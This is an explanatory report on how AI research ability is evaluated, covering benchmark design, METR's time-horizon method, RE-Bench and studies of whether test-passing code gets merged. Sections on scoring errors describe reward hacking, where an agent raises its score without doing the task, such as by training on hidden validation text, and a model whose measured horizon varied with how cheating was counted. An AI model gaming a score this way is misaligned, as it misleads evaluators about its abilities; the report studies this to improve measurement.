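# Long, open-ended evaluations of AI research ability, and what their realism costs

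## What an evaluation of AI research ability consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better, from choosing research questions to running experiments and writing training code. An evaluation of AI research ability tests how much of that work an AI system can do. The system tested is usually an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal and a web browser. Most of these evaluations give the agent a fixed goal and use a program to compute the score. Since 2024, and most actively in 2026, researchers have also tried more open-ended evaluations, in which they give an agent a research question, let it work for days, and ask experts to judge the quality of the result.

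### The work, and why people measure it

AI companies tend to divide research work between two jobs, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, hunt for bugs and collect datasets. Both write up results and keep up with other people's work. *When AI Builds AI* adds that nobody yet has a detailed and widely accepted picture of what AI R&D consists of. Without one, it is hard for test designers to say what share of the job their test covers.

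The share matters because AI systems are much better at some of this work than at the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's internal measurements in 2026, puts the success rate of agents working alone at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. These are the company's estimates about its own tools, and all three tasks are engineering. There is less evidence about the scientist's half of the job. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that current benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mainly cover software engineering and mostly leave out generating and ranking research ideas.

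Developers want the measurement partly because they have made plans that depend on it. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI.) A company can't keep a commitment like that unless it can tell how close it is to the threshold.

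Toner and colleagues describe two worries that safety evaluators have. People may understand and control less of the research if AI does more of it, and everyone has less time to notice and respond to what the new systems can do if the research goes faster. Participants in the workshop disagreed widely about how likely the extreme versions are, and new data may not resolve all of that disagreement, because people with different models of how research works interpret the same data differently. Chan and colleagues list more mundane decisions that governments have to make: what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and where to set regulatory thresholds.

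Outsiders could in principle ask the companies. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did roughly that and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. But the public can read only part of METR's evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A test that anyone can run on a released model gives a narrower view, but other people can check the results.

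### Six parts and two tasks

Any evaluation of AI research ability has six parts: a task, an environment, a budget of time and compute, a grader, a human baseline, and a rule for drawing a conclusion from the results. Suppose a company has a small language model and a new method for training it. One evaluator gives an agent the loss task, "Lower this model's validation loss within eight hours." Another gives it the diagnosis task, "Find out why this training method fails at scale."

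Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers held back from training. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.0 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 5% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 2.9 means about 5.5%. There is nothing to argue about here, so the task itself is short to write down. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that draws its tasks from recent award-winning papers, uses the same ingredients: a starter repository of code, a description with the goal, the constraints and the baseline scores, and a grading program that the agent may call as it works.

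The diagnosis task is worded just as briefly and leaves nearly everything unspecified. "Fails" could mean that training breaks down or only that the method's advantage shrinks, and "scale" could mean the size of the model or the amount of data. It is also unclear what would count as finding out why, since one researcher would be satisfied with a setting that makes the problem go away, while another would want the mechanism. The agent has to settle these questions before it can do anything useful, and the evaluator is partly testing how well it does so.

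The environment is the set of machines, files and tools that the agent can reach. It includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and so turns it into an agent. A sealed container with one graphics processor (GPU) is enough for the loss task, provided the agent can't reach the validation text and train on it. The diagnosis task needs enough hardware to reproduce the failure. It probably also needs web access, since a real researcher would read what others have written about similar failures. But if one of them has already published the explanation, the task measures the agent's ability to search instead of its ability to diagnose.

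In the loss task, the budget is part of the question, because eight hours of training and eighty hours give different losses. In the diagnosis task, the budget limits what evidence the agent can gather. If the failure appears only in large models, and one training run at that size takes two days, an agent with eight hours cannot reproduce the failure even once and can only guess from smaller runs. Budgets of about this size are common. AIRS-Bench, as described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), allows 24 hours on a single high-end GPU, and the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) run for 2 to 12 hours each. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed more in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where agents working on the questions of unpublished papers had six days, 3,000 dollars of credit for model calls, and further credit for GPUs.

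A short script can grade the loss task. To average over many such tasks, the evaluator needs to put the raw scores on a common scale. AIRS-Bench sets 0 at a minimum baseline and 1 at the best published result, and gives 0 to any submission that fails. The diagnosis task ends in a written explanation, which someone has to read. The evaluator can partly check the explanation with a large run, because a correct one should predict a change that makes the failure disappear. But a fix can work even when the explanation is wrong. For example, the agent might blame the learning rate (the size of each training step) when the true cause is a batch of corrupted data that does damage only when the steps are large. Lowering the rate would then help, and it would take an expert to notice that the explanation was wrong.

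An evaluation also needs a measure of how well people do on the same tasks, and this baseline involves many choices. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task. Neither had written the task, and they worked under a soft limit of four hours and were graded by the same procedure as the agent. They could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline reflects people working with AI help. The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead, so the result depends on which person the agent is compared with. The agent's score was also an average over three successful builds, which may overstate its performance if other builds failed.

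Four hours of someone's time costs little compared with the diagnosis task. METR pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour for this kind of work. At that rate, Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would sign up, since a lot of them would have to quit their jobs to find the time.

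The rule that turns results into a conclusion is easy to overlook. For the loss task, the rule might be to run the agent three times and conclude that it matches an engineer at this kind of optimisation if its median result beats the median result of five engineers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses a more elaborate rule, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, that a model completes half the time. For the diagnosis task, there may be only one run and one report. A good report shows that the agent can do such a diagnosis at least once, but a bad one shows little unless the evaluator can work out what went wrong.

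People who have seen much of the same evidence can still disagree at this last step. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Any threshold near two is within that range. The estimate also covers only the kinds of task that are easy to measure, such as the loss task, and mostly leaves out work like the diagnosis task.

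### Long, open-ended, ambiguous, hard to grade

The loss task is an example of what this report calls a clean task, which is self-contained and has a stated goal, fixed resources and a result that a program can score. The diagnosis task differs from the loss task in four ways, but another task could differ in only some of them.

A long-horizon task would take a skilled person days, weeks or longer. An open-ended task has many acceptable approaches and end products. A task is ambiguous if its goal or standard of success is not fully stated, so competent people may disagree on whether someone met it. A task is hard to grade if no quick, inexpensive procedure gives a result that competent people would accept. The table sorts some invented tasks by these definitions.

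| Task | Long | Open-ended | Ambiguous | Hard to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the validation loss within eight hours | no | in method only | no | no |
| Lower it as far as possible within three months | yes | in method only | no | no |
| Say whether the new method will still win with 100 times the compute | no | no | no | yes |
| Argue in one page which of two research directions deserves the money | no | yes | yes | yes |
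| "Improve this code", scored by tests that the agent cannot see | no | yes | yes | no |
| Find out why the training method fails at scale | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second row is the simplest case of a long task with an exact score. Three months of optimisation can involve hundreds of decisions and dead ends, but a script can still score the result with one number. In the third row, the answer is yes or no and everyone agrees on what it means, but checking it may take an enormous training run. So a task can be hard to grade because checking takes a lot of compute, and not only because judges disagree about quality, as they might over the one-page argument. In the fifth row, the task is ambiguous for the agent but not for the evaluator, who uses hidden tests. This may be unfair to the agent, since it may improve the code in some way that the tests ignore.

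How hard a task is to grade also depends on which grader people trust. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of long tasks designed for expert reviewers to grade by hand. Its results commonly reach the public through a variant in which a language model grades the same tasks. Grading became much easier once people accepted the model's grades in place of the experts'.

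People conflate these properties partly because existing tests combine them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's explanation that automatic scoring constrains the form solutions can take, which tends to make its tasks less open-ended than real ones and to remove the need for value judgments. An evaluator who insists on an automatic score will therefore usually end up with clear and narrow tasks as well. Real research combines the opposite properties. Chan and colleagues mention ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback.

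Distinguishing these four properties matters most when an agent fails. If it scores poorly on the diagnosis task, it may have lost track of its work on the third day, interpreted "fails" in a way nobody intended, or done decent work that an impatient reviewer disliked. Each explanation supports a different conclusion about what AI can do, and we can't tell which is right from a single test with all four properties alone.

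### Scalability and realism

Scalability is how easily an evaluator can extend a test to more tasks, runs and models. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven models on 36 tasks, three times each, for a total of 756 runs. Kirgis and colleagues, whose graders needed days for each review, could study only two papers.

Realism is how closely the task, the conditions and the standard of success match the work that the evaluation is supposed to predict, so it depends on what the evaluation is used to claim. The loss task looks artificial as a test of research in general, but it is quite realistic as a test of lowering losses and speeding up code, which companies employ people to do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that efficiency is easy to verify and that companies have already used agents productively to improve it. More realism does not always improve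 measurement. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent with access to the live internet may look up an answer that it could not have worked out, and that the test changes over time as the internet grows.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their long, messy, real-world evaluations come closer to the abilities people care about but give up much of what lets benchmarks scale. This seems true of the tests people have run so far, but it is less clear that it has to be. Some of the difficulty in scaling comes from the work itself, since an experiment may take six days to run. Some comes from the choice of grader or how the evaluator found the task, and those might change. The questions for what follows are how much realism evaluators gain for each loss of scalability, and which claims about AI research require that realism.

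## Why most benchmarks of AI research use clean tasks

An evaluator who sets the loss task does nearly all of the work before the first agent runs. Someone has to write the instructions, prepare the starting code, hide the validation text and check the scoring script, and people have to attempt the task to provide a baseline. After that, testing another model costs little more than computing time and the model's tokens. The diagnosis task takes five minutes to write, but an expert has to read every report an agent submits.

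### What a fixed score buys

The preparation can take a lot of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* relies on more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total, or over a year of full-time work for one person. But METR could use the same human times for all 13 models in that paper, and it reused most of the tasks when it tested later models. Reruns take less work, but METR still skips some model releases because its capacity is limited, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results.

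Reruns matter because a model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, or roughly 1,800 attempts in all. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate for any single task, since a model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed between two and six times in 93% of such sets. Much of this variation averages out over the whole suite, but repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen. METR considers this the main source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

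Fixed tasks also let an evaluator change one thing and hold the rest constant. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks in both and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. An evaluator with a few written reports on the diagnosis task would struggle to notice an effect of that size or trace it to the software.

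Outsiders can also check the score on a clean task, since anyone with the submission and the scoring script should get the same number. METR publishes the data and code behind its analysis, and several people have redone the statistics. But it keeps about 85% of its tasks private, because a model may later train on any that are published.

When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks. METR says the estimate fell because the model is unusually good at optimisation, which several of the public tasks involve, and because a handful of tasks can change the result a lot.

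Developers have another reason to build clean tasks, because they can also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-reward behaviour more likely. The script that grades the loss task could supply that reward without any changes. A company that builds clean tasks for training therefore ends up with something very like a benchmark.

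The effects may already be visible in the trends. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and companies have deliberately sought improvement. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have trained less for that setup, though it had too little early data to be confident that there was no change.

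The usual defence against contamination, where a task's answer is in a model's training data or the model can find it during the test, is to keep the tasks private. This stops the model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar tasks, and it may then improve much faster at clean tasks than at research in general.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, METR, 2024) is one of the best-known clean benchmarks of AI research. It has seven research engineering problems, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. One problem is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a GPU. Others are to fine-tune the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and to build a scaffold that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. Every participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end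 GPUs, and a way to score their progress as they go.

Like AIRS-Bench, RE-Bench puts its results on a common scale, but it measures them against its own reference solutions:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{starting score}}{\text{reference score} - \text{starting score}}$$

The reference score for each problem is the score of a strong solution that the benchmark's designers prepared in advance. Suppose the starting code for the loss task gives a loss of 3.2 and the reference solution reaches 2.8. An agent that gets to 2.9 scores (2.9 − 3.2) / (2.8 − 3.2) = 0.75. An agent that returns the starting code unchanged scores 0, and one that reaches 2.7 beats the reference and scores 1.25. The formula works whether lower or higher values are better, because the signs cancel.

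The scale depends on how much effort the designers put into their own solution. If they had spent another week on the problem and reached a loss of 2.6, the agent with a loss of 2.9 would score 0.5 for the same work. An average over seven environments therefore combines scores measured against seven different solutions, and a score of 0.75 can represent a different level of performance in each.

The experts' results suggest that the problems were reasonably well chosen. Of their attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference, so the tasks were feasible but left room for higher scores. Whether the experts beat the best agents then available, built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they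 scored twice as high as the agents.

Those 32 hours were split across several independent attempts, and Wijk and colleagues took the best result. For people, that meant four experts who each worked alone for eight hours. Agents could divide their time in the same way, which suited them because they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. Both models wrote kernels that ran faster than any produced by the nine experts on that problem.

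Picking the best of many attempts only makes sense if you can quickly and reliably tell which is best. A script can find the lowest loss among a hundred trained models. But if a hundred agents each explain why a training method fails at scale, someone has to read the explanations, and recognising the right one may be nearly as hard as coming up with it. Part of the agents' advantage at short time budgets therefore comes from quick, reliable scoring, which clean tasks have and much of research lacks.

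Wijk and colleagues designed the comparison mainly to rule out automation. They argue that agents that do much worse than experts with the same resources probably can't automate the experts' research. Agents that match the experts may still be unable to automate it, because the test environments, as Wijk and colleagues point out, have a smaller scope, clearer objectives and quicker feedback than real research engineering. This limitation mattered less in 2024, when experts were still ahead at eight hours. The comparison is much less informative once agents pass the tasks, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was passing four of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite between 86% and 100% of the time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed them 0% to 50% of the time.

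### The time horizon

All of RE-Bench's problems take about eight hours, so they can't show how success depends on task length. METR's time-horizon paper combined them with 97 longer and shorter tasks from the HCAST suite and 66 tiny ones that take people a few seconds. In one of the tiny tasks, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for simulating financial trades run about 30 times faster. Programs score all the tasks, and METR sets a pass mark for continuous scores so that each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

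METR then assumes that a model's chance of success falls with the time $t$ that a task takes a person:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

The model's 50% time horizon is $h$: when $t = h$, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of $b$. The slope $b$ determines how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the $h$ and $b$ that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

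$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/b}$$

If $h$ = 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, and the slope $b$ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The model would still fail one in five tasks that take a person that long. With a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be three hours. A slope of 0.6 also implies a 20% chance of success at a 120-hour task, but METR could not have checked this because no task in its suite at the time took longer than 30 hours.

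Better results can lower a model's fitted time horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures at very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so predicted success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. METR had also found a mistake in its method, a penalty term that flattened all the curves. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

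The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When no human attempt has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks depend mostly on such estimates. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

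These errors affect the trend less than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have found stronger people for its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

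Even if the doubling time is reliable, each doubling of the time horizon need not represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the early trend's speed.

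The estimated trend has also changed with the tasks. METR's original suite of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, gave the same figure for the full period but a shorter one for recent models. From the start of 2024, the doubling time was 89 days, compared with 109 on the old suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It still considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the two measure slightly different things.

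According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), TH1.1 was already nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. A suite can only measure how good a model is if the model fails enough of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November 2026 and presented evidence from METR's tests of publicly available models. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

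The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The lengths of these tasks are estimates, so human times are still uncertain, now for the longer tasks used to test more capable models. The update also includes more open-ended tasks, some of which call for research judgement. Matt Putz, a co-author of the report, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. A doubling time is therefore easiest to obtain for tasks that are easy to verify, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do.

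### When the score is wrong

A scoring program checks only what its author thought to check. If an agent on the loss task finds the hidden validation text and trains on it, the script will still report a very low loss. Researchers call raising the score without doing the intended task reward hacking.

The evaluator then has to decide how to count the attempt. Counting it as a failure gives the agent no credit for an ability it may have had but didn't need to use, while counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. The evaluator could instead drop the attempt, but then the remaining sample would over-represent tasks that are hard to cheat on.

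METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much this choice can matter. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. If the slope in the formula is again 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 42% chance of success on a 20-hour task, and a horizon of 270 hours corresponds to 83%. Counting about four in ten attempts at such tasks differently would therefore be enough to multiply the horizon by 24, though this is only a rough guide because the slope would also change in a real fit. The upper figure is also far longer than any task in TH1.1.

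It isn't always obvious what counts as cheating, either. Suppose the agent never touches the validation text but downloads a public dataset that happens to contain most of it. Someone has to read the record of the run and decide whether this was a reasonable way to get more data or a way around the task. The instructions may not cover this case, since their author probably didn't think of it. The loss task then needs the same sort of expert judgement as the diagnosis task.

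Automatic scores can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and an agent passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentions. A competent engineer could fail such a test, while a model that had seen the original fix in training could pass it. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems.

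Faulty tests matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tests wrongly reject good work. If a model fails half the tasks, those tests account for a tenth of its failures. If it fails only 8%, they account for more than half, so most of its failures don't reflect a lack of ability. Evaluators therefore have to check their tests most carefully when the benchmark is about to become too easy.

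When METR revised its original suite of 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, so nearly a third of the tasks needed more than a new time estimate. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to reward-hack. METR had already checked that people could complete the original tasks from the instructions, but a person who does a task as intended may never notice the loophole that an agent later finds.

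## Do clean scores predict real research work?

Suppose a research team has 100 tasks, and a program could score 40 of them. An agent succeeds at 70% of those 40 and at 20% of the other 60. A benchmark built from the team's work and scored by a program can include only those 40 tasks, so the agent's success rate on it is 70%. The agent's success rate across all 100 tasks is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

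This is a selection effect, because the property that gets a task into the benchmark also affects how well agents do on it. Let $s$ be the share of the work that programs can score, $p_c$ the agent's success rate on that share, and $p_m$ its success rate on the rest. The benchmark then overstates the true rate by

$$p_c - \left[s\,p_c + (1-s)\,p_m\right] = (1-s)(p_c - p_m).$$

In the example, the error is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. It disappears if programs can score everything, or if agents do equally well on both kinds of task. Nobody knows $s$ for AI research, but one reason to expect $p_c$ to be larger than $p_m$ is that developers can train models on any task that a program can score. Such training can also distort the trend. If it raises the agent's success to 90% on the 40 clean tasks and 30% on the others, the benchmark score rises by 20 points but the team's true rate rises by only 14.

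Automated scoring can also miss aspects of quality within a single task. Tests can check that code works but not that the next person will be able to maintain it. These omissions are easier to study than the selection of tasks, because people can grade work that a program has already scored.

### The same code, graded twice

For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests to go with their solutions. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the same issues without seeing the tests. METR ran the tests on the agent's code, then reviewed one submission per issue by hand to judge whether the project could merge it (add it to the official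 code) without substantial extra work.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online. It reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was fit to merge. The table shows the share of those submissions with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
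|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two columns are similar, so passing the tests was a poor guide to everything else a project needs. Every submission had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they didn't come from the projects' own developers.

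Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests, so the sample is tiny. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, reviewers would reject all four about 6% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour in the time-horizon tests, so 38% on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is roughly what one would expect. The clean score predicted fairly well how often the agent would pass tests on real tasks, but poorly predicted how often its code would be usable.

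The study doesn't measure the selection effect, though. METR chose issues that came with good tests, so all 18 are like the 40 clean tasks in the example, and results on the other 60 could be better or worse. Both projects are also large and mature, with strict standards for documentation and style that may not matter to a researcher who needs a script for one experiment.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger follow-up. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 submissions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

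The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 changes. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose work they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. With 47 changes, sampling error alone gives the 68% a range of about 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

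A rejection rate of one half is better than the earlier result, but METR reviewed so few passing submissions in 2025 that the two are compatible. The tasks were also smaller this time, with the original human changes averaging about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the first study.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores. Merge rates can also miss progress because each decision is yes or no. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, but many submissions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

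### What METR's tasks leave out

Both studies used tasks that a program could score at least partly. METR later published a list of the time-horizon paper's limitations, written by one of its main authors, which includes several ways the tasks differ from real work. The tasks need little context, whereas an engineer at a company relies on months of knowledge about its code. They are also well defined and self-contained, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. The author points out that a time horizon of three years would have no clear meaning, because no task involves going back and forth with a person. It could describe an AI that works with a manager's usual feedback or one that works entirely alone.

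Real tasks are also messier, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had tried to measure how much this matters. METR's researchers gave each of its longer tasks one point for each of 16 properties it had, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, an environment that changes while the agent works, or the possibility of making a mistake that can't be undone. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

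Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But METR found that newer models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

If messiness lowers success without slowing improvement, agents will reach any given success rate on messy work too, only later. But if the penalty of eight points per point of messiness also continued to hold, going from an average task to a research paper with a messiness score of 12 would cut the success rate by about 70 points, which is more than most models' success rate on hard tasks. There is no good reason to assume that either the rate of improvement or the penalty stays the same that far beyond the range METR tested. Programs scored even the messiest of these tasks, so the analysis covers only part of what makes research messy.

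### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also study the missing tasks by looking at what their own researchers ask agents to do. Researchers assign these tasks because they want the work done, not to test the agents. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

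The grading is less solid. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each session had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This brings back a version of the selection effect, because it probably excludes the tasks that are hardest to judge. If a quarter of all sessions were uncertain and agents succeeded in 20% of the uncertain ones, a measured success rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of about 40%.

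The results by type of work don't fit the opening example very well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating environments to train and test models. Agents do better at explaining things to colleagues, which a program can't easily score, than at writing code, which a program can at least run. Answering a question may take less time than building an environment, and an AI grader may score fluent text more generously. Still, agents may not be worse at everything that is hard to score.

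Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period. According to the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the chart shows that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

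Naam compares these figures with the 80% time horizons that benchmarks would predict. He estimates those from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that five more points on it double the horizon. This method predicts about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six hours for Google's. The companies' own data give 16 minutes and nine minutes, so the predictions are 33 and 41 times as long as the real horizons.

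Those nine- and six-hour figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam mentions is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, and newer models should do better than Mythos Preview. So extrapolation accounts for some, but not most, of the gap. The two ratios may not be comparable with each other, because Naam describes only OpenAI's figure as corrected for bad requests.

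Some of the gap comes from looking at 80% success instead of 50%. Fitting the time-horizon curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's lowest figure for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 11.3 hours, about five times as long. The comparison is loose because the agents used in October were probably better than Sol, but a factor of five is still much smaller than 33.

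The same choice affects how fast agents seem to improve. OpenAI's March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13. By October, seven months later, the 50% horizon had grown by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon had hardly changed. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, and this rough calculation is consistent with his claim. But the 80% figures lie well outside the two ranges of task length, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put October's anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes.

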